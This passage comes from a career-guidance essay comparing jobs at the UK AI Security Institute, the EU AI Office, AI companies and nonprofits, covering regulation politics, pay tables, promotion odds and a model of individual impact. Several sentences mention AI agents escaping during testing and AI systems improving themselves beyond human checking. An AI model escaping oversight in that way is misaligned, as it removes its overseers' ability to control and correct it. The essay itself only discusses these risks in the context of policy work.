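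This result also makes the pre-release tests more useful. If the gap stays the same, a dangerous ability that AISI finds in a closed model in April will appear between August and November in a model anyone can download. That gives defenders a rough deadline, even if the American company never releases its own model.

AISI has also published a large study in *Science* of how AI models persuade people. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the US, use Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests, so an engineer who improves Inspect can affect tests that other organisations run. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Inspect could become the industry standard if the government keeps supporting it. They also suggest research on how to verify developers' claims and trace AI agents' actions, but warn AISI not to overstretch its technical staff.

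Much of this work, like some of the AISI research that Irving praised, could also be done at a university or a well-funded nonprofit. As AISI shifts towards it, applicants have more reason to ask whether a government job is the best place to do it.

### Institutes in other countries

Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up bodies like AISI, often with British help, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Some of these governments would surely have created something similar anyway, given how quickly AI was advancing. But British staff gave them a working model to copy and free software to start with, which probably saved them time.

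The United States has moved in the same direction. In May 2026 its government signed agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, and it had renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)). The New York Times reported that month that the Trump administration was considering model-vetting rules with some similarities to the British approach. Mythos had alarmed US officials by then, so the model may have influenced the American plans more than AISI's example did.

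If AISI did influence the Americans, its success delayed its own access to models, because once the US government wanted to test models itself, it also wanted to go first. More governments testing frontier models is probably good for safety, even when it makes AISI less special. But this matters to someone choosing a job, because AISI may not gain privileged access to models as it gains influence over other governments.

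Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and AISI is due to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Inc. Russia reports that the draft standards will be voluntary and will cover how companies monitor their models, what they disclose about automated research and how they manage risks. The drafts could have more effect abroad than in Britain, because the European Commission or an American state could make the standards mandatory and enforce them with fines.

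## How British and EU priorities have shifted since 2024

British ministers promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models in July 2024 but hadn't introduced them by early December 2026, though they kept adding to AISI's funding. The EU postponed many of its AI rules but kept those for frontier models, and its power to enforce them began on schedule. People who joined AISI or the EU to work on frontier AI could therefore count on that work continuing, unlike those who joined the British government to help pass an AI law.

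### A promise and a new name in Britain

The Labour Party won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. That month's King's Speech, which set out the government's planned laws, repeated the aim in vaguer words but included no AI bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would legislate within the next year. He planned to make the companies' voluntary commitments binding and give AISI more independence from ministers.

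Ministers then seemed to lose interest in AI safety. About 60 countries signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at the Paris summit in February 2025, but Britain and the United States refused. The British government said it refused because the text was too vague about global governance and had too little on national security. The refusal is therefore weak evidence that Britain no longer cared about dangerous AI, though it put Britain on the American side of a public disagreement.

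Three days after the summit, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Under Rishi Sunak, the Conservative Prime Minister who founded it, the institute was to study risks from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Kyle said in DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work "won't change", but he removed bias and freedom of speech from it and added a criminal misuse team, run with the Home Office, to study crimes such as the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images.

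But Kyle kept AISI working on loss of human control, the subject that worries many AI safety researchers most. He said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that its scientists would still study how AI could undermine human control, along with cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. He also told Parliament, in *Letter AI Security Institute*, that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. After February 2025, a researcher on algorithmic discrimination therefore had much less reason to apply to AISI, a specialist in fraud or online abuse had more reason, and someone studying loss of control could carry on much as before.

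### Two years without a bill

Ministers first expected to publish the AI bill around the end of 2024, then delayed it until at least the following summer. In June 2025 Kyle was planning a broader bill for the next session of Parliament that would also cover copyright. This brought in a second fierce dispute, between AI companies and the creative industries, and made a quick law even less likely.

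In May 2026 an MP asked whether voluntary commitments through AISI were still enough. According to Westminster Brief's transcript, the minister replied that existing rules apply to AI at the point of use and that the government had taken new powers over unregulated chatbots. Rules at the point of use can stop a bank from using AI unfairly, but they do little about a model that escapes during testing.

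By then ministers talked at least as much about owning AI technology as about controlling it. In Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a record of a House of Lords debate in June, a minister described £1.6 billion of investment in British AI capabilities, including £500 million for British AI companies and £1.1 billion for hardware, and praised AISI's early access to Anthropic's models. The government could evidently support the industry while testing its products, but a civil servant who wanted to work on AI in 2025 or early 2026 would probably have found more openings in supporting the industry than in writing rules for frontier developers.

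Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026, and the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic became public within weeks. The new minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said in August that he would consider regulation if voluntary testing stopped protecting the public (IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*). In September Burnham gave him a seat at the cabinet table, which he said had "lifted the level of the conversation" about AI in government (LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*).

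Narayan still wouldn't commit to a law. In a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, Narayan (2026) said he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He also denied having written to cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before. A separate committee of MPs and peers had recently called for an AI bill and an independent oversight body with the power to impose sanctions, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. A backbencher had also introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, the latest of several such attempts described in Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. Backbenchers' bills rarely become law without the government's support.

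AISI did much better than the bill. It received £240 million from the government in 2025, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, enough for a little over three and a half years at £66 million a year. The further £120 million promised in October 2026 should extend that or pay for more staff. Although no law requires the government to keep the institute, it has survived a change of governing party, two changes of prime minister and the abolition of its parent department. But the next general election is due by August 2029, and only Conservative and Labour governments have so far had to decide whether to keep funding it.

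### The measures of October 2026

On 12 October, at Imperial College London, Narayan announced the government's first response to the summer's incidents. He promised to use frontier models to find weaknesses in government computer systems and to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. The amendments would cover the reporting and review of serious AI incidents and "near misses" (Infosecurity Magazine). He also told AI companies not to release systems whose risks they couldn't adequately control, and said the government would "legislate wherever necessary" (Tech.eu).

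Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who had complained that developers faced no new obligation, pointed out that the government's other plans were tentative. It would "consider" stronger protections, "explore" changes to the bill and "look at" near-miss reporting. She added that the duty to report might fall only on an incident's victims, such as a hospital or power company, and not on the company whose model caused it (ITPro). If she is right, the British government would learn about an escaped agent only after the agent had broken into something important and somebody there had noticed, even though OpenAI might have known for weeks and had no duty to report it.

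The announcement did more for people who work on cyber defence. Government teams had already used frontier AI to find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities, and a central monitoring service had cut the time needed to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. Ministers can easily justify funding work that produces such quick, measurable results. An engineer who wants a secure government career could do well in cyber defence, although she would mostly be protecting Britain from dangerous AI rather than making AI safer.

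### Ten gaps and a proposed regulator

Byrne's committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. It called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and found ten gaps in British safeguards, which are set out in Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*:

1. Ministers haven't defined which harms are unacceptable or how much risk is too much.
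2. No public body has a legal right of access to models.
3. Developers' safety claims don't need independent verification.
4. Controls on training, testing, internal use and containment are too weak.
5. Developers can deploy a high-risk system without a mandatory, independently scrutinised safety assessment.
6. They don't have to report incidents or near misses.
7. The government has no power to restrict or halt unsafe development and deployment.
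8. Safeguards are inadequate for models that can't be recalled after release.
9. The rules on liability are inadequate, and so are victims' routes to redress.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The committee proposes a new regulator, separate from AISI. The regulator could demand independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause risky training and tests, delay or ban a model's deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. Ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept, AISI would give them technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce their decision.

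Keeping the two bodies separate benefits AISI, since companies may speak more freely to scientists who can't punish them. But the regulator would need its own technical staff to judge what companies told it, and would have to recruit many of them from the same small group that AISI wants to hire. The AI Office does both jobs and, for models on the EU market, already has powers that correspond to the second, sixth and seventh gaps. The committee's plan would go further than EU law in one important way, by clearly covering a model's development, where the AI Act's reach is disputed.

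For someone choosing a job in early 2027, the regulator is only a possibility. By convention ministers reply to a select committee within two months, so they have until about mid-January. Even if they agree, Parliament has to pass the bill and somebody has to set up the regulator. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers two years after the AI Act entered into force, and a similar delay in Britain would put the first investigations around 2029 or 2030. Someone who wants legal power sooner can find it in Brussels, though a technical adviser in London may have the most influence while officials are writing a bill.

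### AISI's letter and Burnham's response

Eleven days after the committee's report, AISI's directors sent Burnham their four-page letter, which the government published on 30 November. Besides the conclusion Burnham read to MPs, de Zoete and Burnikell warned that using AI to build new models could noticeably speed up progress as early as 2027, and that even partly automating research would be dangerous. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to leave some of the checking to other AI systems. Errors those systems miss could then affect later models (Inc. Russia). Clear signs that AI had begun to improve itself without people might appear only after the process had started, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relays a Politico report.

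Burnham told MPs that the world couldn't wait until the G20 summit in November 2027 to act (The Straits Times). He will chair the new cabinet committee on AI. His office pointed to £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but did not say how much would go to each (10 Downing Street).

Burnham's office mentioned only one law in its announcement, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which will require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and impose tougher fines on those that cut corners. These measures are useful, especially after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before, but they don't address the letter's warning about loss of control. To deal with that risk, Burnham was relying on voluntary standards and an international agreement, which will be hard to get because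 Donald Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails (WSOC-TV).

AISI's staff therefore have more of the Prime Minister's attention than they did a year earlier, but no more legal power. That attention may lead to new posts, though none for technical staff had appeared by late November.

### The EU's turn to competitiveness

The EU became less enthusiastic about regulation after passing its AI law. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published *The Future of European Competitiveness*, a report the Commission had requested. He argued that Europe was falling behind the United States in technology, partly because of heavy regulation. He counted about 100 EU laws that focus on technology. The Commission that took office that December made competitiveness one of its main aims. At the Paris summit, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen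 announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion of investment in AI.

The same week, the Commission said it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, which it had proposed in 2022, because it saw no prospect of agreement between governments and the European Parliament. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue, by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. Victims can still use a revised EU law on defective products, which covers software and which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. But an official who had spent more than two years on the liability proposal would have achieved little through that work.

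American pressure grew at the same time. In Paris the US vice-president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Negotiations on the directive had already been stuck for a long time, so his speech may not be why it was withdrawn. In April 2025 the US government wrote to the Commission to object to the draft Code of Practice, but the Commission published the Code in July anyway. In August Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies.

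In December 2025 the pressure extended to individuals, when the United States banned Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had overseen EU digital policy, from entering the country. The US objected to the EU's rules for online platforms, not the AI Act, and Breton was far more prominent than any model tester. Still, spending a few years at the AI Office enforcing EU law against American companies could make it harder to work in San Francisco or Washington afterward.

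### What the 2026 amendments changed

In July 2025, after dozens of European companies asked for a two-year delay to the AI Act, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier ruled out any pause or grace period. In September, Draghi called for a pause to the high-risk rules, and in November the Commission proposed one. The resulting amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started to apply.

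These duties cover AI used for tasks such as sorting job applications or assessing borrowers. The amendments delayed them by 16 months, or by a year for AI inside regulated products. The Commission argued that companies couldn't reasonably comply before the technical standards were ready. That was fair, since the standards were badly late, but it also shows how a government can postpone a law without arguing against its aims.

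The extra duties for models with systemic risk remained in place, and the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August as planned. The Commission also used the amendments to widen the office's remit. It wanted the office, rather than national authorities, to supervise AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines.

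An expert on hiring algorithms who joined the Commission in 2026 would now work longer on standards and guidance before seeing any enforcement. An expert on frontier models would not have faced that delay, but the office needs more staff for its wider remit. The roughly 40 contract posts planned for 2027 depend on the last year of the EU's current seven-year budget, and governments are still negotiating the next one.

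EU law is harder to reverse than a British minister's promise, because governments and the European Parliament must both agree to any change. But they passed these amendments in only eight months, so the rules for frontier models are not guaranteed to last. The Commission could also weaken the rules without a new law, by opening few cases and accepting poor answers. Weak enforcement is the greater risk for an engineer in the safety unit, because it would leave her in a job that had lost much of its purpose.

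### Joining before a crisis

Some people conclude from this record that government is a poor place to work when politicians aren't interested. The best evidence for this view is the experience of the officials who worked on Britain's delayed AI bill. A nonprofit researcher could have spent those two years criticising the delay in public, whereas AISI's staff have strict non-disclosure agreements. According to Mint, many AISI staff privately want the government to intervene more.

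The opposing view is that people need to be in government before a crisis because they can't get there quickly enough once it starts. In 2025, when Whittlestone advised preparing for a crisis, one looked distant. The attack on Hugging Face was in July 2026, and by the end of November Narayan had announced his measures, Byrne's committee had reported and Burnham had called for an international agreement. Someone who applied to the AI Office that summer after reading about the attack was applying for a post planned for 2027.

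AISI's letter also supports this view, since AISI did much of the research behind it while ministers were promising growth and, in Kyle's words, rejecting "the doomsayers and the pessimists". Jade Leung became the Prime Minister's AI adviser during the same period. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (August 2025) was mostly about the economic benefits of AI. She was still in the post a year later, when the incidents began, and knew both the technology and the people in Downing Street.

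How much this matters to an individual depends on how often such moments come and how long she stays. If the chance of a surge in political interest were 25% each year, and the years were independent, the chance of at least one during a three-year stay would be:

1 − 0.75^3 ≈ 58%

She would also have a 42% chance of leaving before any surge came, so she needs work that is worth doing in quiet years. Testers at AISI have such work, because companies repair safeguards whether or not ministers are paying attention. The AI Office's staff have it too, as long as their superiors let them enforce the law. An official who only drafts a bill takes a much bigger risk, although a good draft can be used later, and the British one may soon be useful.

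Having experts in government before a crisis doesn't guarantee that the crisis will help their work. AISI had plenty of experts in the summer of 2026, but the government still put most of its early effort into cyber defence. People outside government can prepare for a crisis too. Former employees of AI companies gave Byrne's committee some of its most critical evidence, and think tanks can write a model bill at least as freely as civil servants. But outsiders have much more trouble getting confidential test results or the trust of a prime minister who needs advice by the next morning. The case for joining government early is therefore strongest for people who would test models or advise ministers directly, and weaker for those who would mainly contribute policy ideas.

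Anyone who applies now will probably start during a period of high political interest, or just after it. Burnham called it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had risen up the agenda since July. Interest can fall just as fast, since only 15 months separated Sunak's safety summit at Bletchley Park from Vance's speech in Paris. At the same pace, it would be low again by early 2028, a few months after the Manchester summit. Someone who started in mid-2027 might then have less than a year with ministers who were eager to listen, followed by a longer period preparing for interest to return.

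## Pay, promotion and what the experience is worth later

The engineer with four job offers would give up a lot of money by choosing AISI over an AI company, while a policy analyst who left a nonprofit for the Commission might get a pay rise. Promotion is slow in both London and Brussels, though AISI lets technical specialists skip most of the wait. The AI Office hires technical specialists on contracts of at most six years.

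### What each job pays

The AI Security Institute's July 2026 advert for a security engineer lists its technical pay levels, and Markson (2026), in *Civil Service Statistics*, reports median pay for ordinary officials. AMLA, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority, publishes examples of take-home pay for contract agents. *Remuneration* (2025), from Fusion for Energy, another EU agency, gives basic pay for permanent officials' grades. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training* (2026) advertises a job in London. The Alan Turing Institute, a research charity, also hires policy analysts there.

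| Job | Pay before tax | Take-home pay | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI technical staff | £65,000–£145,000 a year | | July 2026 |
| UK official, higher or senior executive officer | £43,930 a year (median) | | April 2026 |
| UK official, Grade 6 or 7 | £65,830 a year (median) | | April 2026 |
| UK senior civil servant | £95,540 a year (median) | | April 2026 |
| New EU contract agent, graduate-level work | €4,449 a month | about €3,860 a month | July 2025 scale |
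| New permanent EU official, AD5 | €6,153 a month | about €6,000 a month with allowances | July 2025 scale; take-home from early 2026 |
| Anthropic research engineer, London | £260,000–£370,000 a year | | March 2026 |
| Turing Institute policy analyst | £45,000–£50,000 a year | | August 2026 |

AISI pays its technical staff a base salary of £39,850 to £74,605, which is close to what ordinary officials earn, plus a technical allowance of £25,150 to £70,395. Its pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base. The lowest band seems to have stayed at £65,000 to £75,000 in total for a while. An earlier advert, preserved in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, offered the same range with a smaller base and a larger allowance. The higher base now adds about £1,200 a year in pension contributions, but inflation has reduced what £65,000 to £75,000 will buy.

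Even so, an AISI engineer on £105,000 earns more than the typical senior civil servant. Senior civil servants hold roughly the top 8,000 posts in an organisation of half a million people.

The EU is less able to compete for specialists because a contract agent's entry grade depends on years of experience. The European Defence Agency's *Remuneration* (2025) puts everyone with between 5 and 17 years in the same grade. An engineer with 15 years at leading AI companies would start on the same basic pay as one with six years at any employer, currently about €5,034 a month. EU staff with dependent children also get about €527 a month for each child, plus a household allowance.

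*More EAs should consider working for the EU*, written by Commission staff, gives the take-home figure for permanent officials. That figure probably includes the allowance for people who have moved from another country, because basic pay at the entry grade is only €153 higher than it, before EU tax and other deductions. A Belgian working in Brussels should expect to take home less.

### An engineer's three years

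Suppose AISI offers the engineer £110,000, the middle of its level 5 band. Over three years, her pay and AISI's pension contributions would come to:

3 × (£110,000 + 0.2897 × £61,620) ≈ £384,000

At the bottom of Anthropic's range she would earn:

3 × £260,000 = £780,000

Over the three years, the difference is almost £400,000 before tax. At 2025–26 tax and national insurance rates, she would take home about £72,000 a year from AISI and £150,000 from Anthropic, a difference of about £230,000 over the same period. At AISI's top level, the gap before tax would fall to £280,000. Anthropic also gives its staff equity, so the real gap is probably larger than any of these figures.

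People usually defend civil service pay by pointing to the pension, which, according to the British think tank the Institute for Government, in effect removes about half of the pay gap with the private sector. For this engineer, it would remove only about 12% of the gap. Government pay seems to work tolerably well for people whose other offers come from ordinary employers, but AI companies pay far more.

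She also couldn't tell herself that the company salary was compensation for less worthwhile work. Anthropic has advertised a London job in alignment research at the same £260,000 to £370,000, so a safety researcher can earn that much without working to make models more capable. The gap also grows with seniority. AISI's pay stops at £145,000, while another Anthropic advert, copied on Built In as *Research Engineer, Science of Scaling*, goes up to £630,000. This may help explain why Irving found it so much easier to hire junior people than senior researchers.

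The money's effect on her impact depends on what she would do with it. If she would spend it on herself, giving up £230,000 is a personal sacrifice, and many people would reasonably refuse to make it. If she would donate it, it would cover a Turing policy analyst's salary for almost five years, and she has to weigh the loss of that work against the good she does in government. 80,000 Hours preferred a well-chosen civil service job to earning to give, but it reached that view before AI companies offered engineers salaries like these.

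### An analyst's three years

For someone who writes policy papers, the comparison looks quite different. A new permanent EU official with the insiders' take-home pay would receive:

36 × €6,000 = €216,000

A Turing policy analyst on £47,500 would take home about £37,700 a year, again at 2025–26 rates. If a pound buys €1.15, that comes to:

3 × £37,700 × 1.15 ≈ €130,000

The official would be about €86,000 better off. Without the allowance for moving country, she might take home nearer €5,000 a month and still be well ahead. A contract agent on AMLA's figure would receive about €139,000 over the same period, slightly more than the analyst. The analyst's job isn't more secure either, because the Turing Institute advertised it as a fixed-term contract.

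The Turing Institute is a single research charity that employs many academics, so it is a limited guide to nonprofit pay. An AI safety nonprofit with a rich donor may pay its analysts considerably more. But a London nonprofit would have to pay about £90,000 before tax to match €6,000 a month, so an analyst can compare her salary with that figure to see whether an EU post would mean a pay cut. Exchange rates and rents also affect the comparison, though Brussels is usually cheaper than London.

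In Britain, government and nonprofit analysts earn about the same. The median salary for a higher or senior executive officer is about £3,600 below the middle of the Turing Institute's range, but the civil service pension would probably more than make up the difference. Government work means a large pay cut mainly for people whom an AI company would hire at a high salary. Technical staff at nonprofits also give up that salary, and some give up more than they would in government. In September 2026 the Turing Institute offered a research engineer £45,505 to £51,241, less than half of what a level 5 engineer gets at AISI.

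### Promotion in the civil service

The older 80,000 Hours profile estimated that a graduate trainee takes about 4 years to reach Grade 7, the level of an experienced policy adviser, and about 15 to reach the senior civil service. More recent figures suggest that it has become easier to reach Grade 7 but harder to move from there into the senior civil service. The Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that the number of officials at Grades 6 and 7 has grown by 132% since 2010, while the number of senior civil servants has grown by 52%. Departments had promoted people early, or advertised the same work at a higher grade, because they couldn't offer proper pay rises.

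As a result, more people are now waiting for each senior post. In 2016 there were about eight officials at Grades 6 and 7 for every senior civil servant, and by 2026 there were about 11. The senior group has stayed at 1.5% of the workforce for five years, so most openings come from people leaving. About 10.2% of its members left it in 2024–25, according to Civil Service World's *Promotion avoidance, pay tourism and AI-generated applications*. If every one of those vacancies had gone to someone at Grade 6 or 7, the average official's chance of promotion that year would have been:

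10.2% × 1.5 ÷ 16.7 ≈ 0.9%

Over the 11 years between the two points in the 80,000 Hours estimate, this adds up to roughly one chance in ten. An ambitious official in a fashionable subject will do better than the average, and many of her colleagues don't want a senior job. But the 15 years applies only to people who succeeded, so a graduate planning her career can't count on promotion after that time.

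Senior pay was also 24% lower in 2025 than in 2010 after inflation, although pay across the civil service as a whole had roughly recovered. An official promoted from the middle of Grades 6 and 7 to the middle of the senior group would gain about £30,000 a year before tax, which wouldn't be enough reason to take the job unless she also wanted the influence.

Many civil servants feel they have to change jobs to get promoted or even get a pay rise. This is awkward for someone who joined to work on AI, because the next vacancy may be in housing or pensions. The rate at which officials left their departments fell from 12.7% in 2023–24 to 8.9% in 2024–25, mostly because fewer of them moved between departments. The Institute for Government warns against concluding that the problem is solved. Recruitment freezes had probably left officials with fewer jobs to move to, and the reasons for moving remain.

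Officials who work on AI can now change departments without changing subject, since AI work is split between the Cabinet Office and the business department. But openings are hard to find in both. In 2025 the Cabinet Office planned to lose 1,200 staff, and the business department planned to cut 1,500 jobs. These plans predate Burnham's reorganisation, and new money for AI may protect AI teams.

In the Commission, basic pay rises from €6,153 a month at AD5 to €10,083 at AD9 and €14,604 at AD12, but influence depends more on the unit than on rank. An official in an influential unit could therefore have the most influence early in her career, and might lose some by accepting a promotion elsewhere.

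### Skipping the queue

AISI hires technical specialists directly into well-paid posts, without requiring years in junior policy jobs first. An engineer can therefore start on a salary that an ordinary official might never reach. Applicants send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests, and have two to four interviews, one of them with AISI's leaders. According to its advert, the security post is outside the government's standard pay framework for digital staff because the work needs deep expertise in frontier AI.

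But direct entry gives her a specialist's job without authority over policy. If she later moved to lead a policy team, she would presumably lose the technical allowance. Her pay at level 5 would then fall from about £110,000 to £61,620, unless the new job had a higher base salary. Few people would accept a cut of more than 40% to gain more influence, so AISI's pay system may keep some of its best technical people out of the policy jobs where officials with their knowledge are rarest.

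AISI itself also has few opportunities for promotion at the top. Moving from Level 6 to Level 7 raises the allowance by at least £10,000 but doesn't increase the pension, because both levels have a base salary of £74,605. To advance further, staff have to manage people, take one of a handful of leadership posts or leave.

At the AI Office, the problem is instead that specialists cannot stay indefinitely. The European Commission plans to hire contract agents in 2027 on one-year contracts, with extensions up to a total of six years. Someone who starts in June 2027 must leave by June 2033, however well she performs, unless she finds another kind of post. Even the first renewal matters in enforcement work, since a case could easily outlast a one-year contract.

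Temporary agents, who fill posts that permanent officials could hold, have slightly more status but less time in the job. *Make a difference* (2025), the European Commission's vacancy notice for a team leader in the AI Office's regulation unit, offered a first contract of one to three years, which the Commission could extend once by up to two years. Applicants needed at least five years of legal experience, including four leading or coordinating a team. Yet outsiders would normally start at the graduate grade, AD5. The Commission could raise this to AD6 or AD7, and to AD8 only in very exceptional circumstances. Existing officials and people who had passed a competition also had priority over outsiders.

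The secure way to stay is to pass a competition, which few candidates do. The timing may be a bigger obstacle than the low pass rate. The EU held its general graduate competition in 2019 and not again until 2026, according to *What do you need to know to pass EPSO?* (Heinz, 2026). A contract agent who arrived just after the 2019 competition could have reached the six-year limit before the next one. Specialist competitions open more often, and in June 2026 the Commission ran an internal competition for AD5 posts, with 100 places. It would help an applicant to ask which of these competitions her contract would let her enter.

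Short contracts are bad for the AI Office too. By her fifth year, a model tester would know how each company writes its safety reports and which answers tend to hide a problem, but her successor would have to learn this from scratch.

### When a slow climb still pays off

Forecasts of when very advanced AI will arrive range from the late 2020s to the middle of the century, and spending 15 years working up to a senior post makes sense only under some of them. Suppose one graduate joins the ordinary civil service in 2027, aiming for a senior post in 2042. Another person joins AISI as a specialist in the same year and stays in that kind of work.

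| Advanced AI arrives in | Specialist's years of relevant work before then | Graduate's years in a senior post before then |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 2 | 0 |
| 2035 | 8 | 0 |
| 2042 | 15 | 0 |
| 2050 | 23 | 8 |

If all four dates were equally likely, the specialist could expect 12 years of relevant work and the graduate two years in a senior post. Each senior year would then have to do six times as much good as a year at AISI for the graduate's route to match the specialist's. If the graduate had only a one in three chance of reaching a senior post, each senior year would have to do 18 times as much good. With the same chance of promotion, but a 10% chance of the 2050 date and the rest split evenly among the earlier dates, it would have to do about 37 times as much.

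The 80,000 Hours budget calculation gives some support to ratios of this size. It assigns £157 million to each senior civil servant, about 26 times its figure for officials at graduate level and above. On that crude measure, rising to a senior post would be worthwhile if the four dates were equally likely, but not if 2050 were unlikely. The measure overstates the value of promotion, because most senior officials don't work on AI, while the specialist works on frontier models from her first week.

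The calculation understates what the graduate could achieve because it leaves out her work before 2042. By 2031 she could be a Grade 7 official drafting an AI bill or advising a minister during a crisis. If she works on AI throughout and advanced AI arrives in 2035, she would still have had four useful years at that level. Spending a decade on unrelated subjects to become senior enough to work on AI later is the plan that fares worst.

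The value of seniority also depends on how long governments go on making important decisions after advanced AI arrives. If it arrives in 2040, someone who reaches a senior post in 2042 could still be extremely useful if years of difficult decisions remain, but would be too late if the decisive choices were made within months. Nobody knows which is more likely, so a graduate who enjoys government for its own sake shouldn't leave it because of one forecast. But she has good reason to ask for an AI post now and treat promotion as a bonus.

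The AI Office's time limit seems much less serious for people who expect the important decisions about AI to come soon. A six-year contract that starts in 2027 covers any decisions made before 2033. Someone who expects them in 2045 loses far more when the contract ends, and has more reason to try to become a permanent official.

### What the work teaches and where people go next

A security engineer at AISI would practise skills that companies also want. She would get five days a year for learning, money for conferences, and some freedom to publish, which could let a later employer see what she had done. A model tester's skills are harder to find elsewhere, because few organisations outside the leading companies and a small number of evaluators do this work.

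Irving's *Reflections on AISI* suggests that working in government also broadened his work. At first he spent about 80% of his advisory time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe. By the end he spent about 80% of it on a wide range of subjects across most of AISI's research teams. Some of his favourite meetings brought machine-learning researchers together with lawyers and civil servants to decide how the government should deal with AI. An engineer at a company might seldom attend such meetings, but a junior tester at AISI might not be invited to many either.

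A technology specialist in the AI Office would learn from working alongside lawyers how to turn a technical suspicion into a case that could survive a challenge in court. Very few engineers can do that, and more will need to if Britain sets up the regulator that MPs have proposed.

The AISI leavers whose next jobs are public have mostly stayed in AI safety, at Resolution or the Cooperative AI Foundation. People can go from AISI to founding or leading a nonprofit, but these cases don't show that working at AISI caused this, since Irving, for one, was already a senior researcher when he joined. A chief scientist's next job also gets far more publicity than that of a tester who leaves for a bank after 18 months. A candidate could learn more by asking AISI what the last five people to leave her prospective team went on to do.

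The AI Office has hardly had time to produce a comparable record. The Commission set it up in 2024, and someone who joined that year on a six-year contract could stay until 2030. The first large group of departures will show whether companies, law firms and national regulators compete for its former staff.

The old 80,000 Hours profile again has the least encouraging evidence about later jobs. It found that people generally thought moving from business into the civil service was easier than moving the other way. Private employers worried that former officials would struggle with profit-driven work and taking risks. The civil service also prefers all-rounders, so a policy official may leave with strong writing and judgement but no skill that a company urgently needs. The profile also found that an official's experience was good preparation for think tanks and nonprofits.

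That finding probably applies much less to AISI's technical staff. Their daily work resembles a company's, and Anthropic tells applicants for a London research job that they don't need formal certifications. A good engineer could plausibly spend three years at AISI and then earn a company salary, losing only the higher pay for those years and perhaps some valuable shares. The risk is greater for an engineer who stops writing code to become a policy adviser, because her technical skills would become outdated quickly.

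Moving from the AI Office to a company may be more delicate. The Commission warns in its call that the posts are subject to conflict-of-interest rules, and a company may be either very keen or very reluctant to hire an official who has just sent it a list of hostile questions. Anyone who hopes to work for a frontier developer afterwards should ask before signing what restrictions would apply when she leaves, and for how long.

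## How much difference one person makes in government, a company or a nonprofit

Employers publish salaries and contract lengths, but nobody publishes how far a particular tester or lawyer changed a decision. Any comparison of impact therefore rests on guesses, and a simple model shows which guesses matter most:

expected impact = (chance of a post that touches an important decision) × (change one holder makes to it) × (stakes) × (share a replacement wouldn't have achieved) − (expected harm)

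Suppose an applicant has a 10% chance of getting such a post and could improve the decision by 2%. Getting the decision entirely right would be worth 1,000 units of good, and a replacement would have achieved three-quarters of what she did. Before subtracting harm, her expected impact is:

0.1 × 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.25 = 0.5 units

If her expected harm were 0.6 units, the world would be slightly better off without her application.

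### Why the numbers are so uncertain

Applicants can rarely tell which posts will involve an important decision. One civil servant told 80,000 Hours that during a Treasury review she determined how £250 million was spent, by influencing senior officials while ministers looked only at larger sums. An applicant would have been unlikely to guess this from her job title.

The change one person makes is hard to see even afterwards. 80,000 Hours compares government decisions to elections, in which one person's influence usually changes nothing but occasionally tips the balance. If an official had a 1 in 200 chance of tipping each decision she worked on, and worked on 20 in her career, her chance of ever tipping one would be:

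1 − 0.995^20 ≈ 10%

Nine out of ten such officials would retire without having changed the outcome of any decision, and the tenth might never know that she had changed one. So it's not surprising that many civil servants told 80,000 Hours they didn't feel influential. Their experience is only weak evidence against the job, because most of the expected value comes from rare successes.

People disagree most about the stakes. Someone who thinks AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe will value safety work 20 times as highly as someone who thinks the chance is 1%. But this disagreement matters less for choosing between jobs than for deciding whether to work on AI at all. If three jobs address the same danger, doubling the stakes doubles the good and the harm in all three, so it doesn't change which is best.

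Nobody can observe what someone else would have done in the same job, and harm is hard to measure because people who knew they were causing it would usually stop.

### Would the next candidate have done the same?

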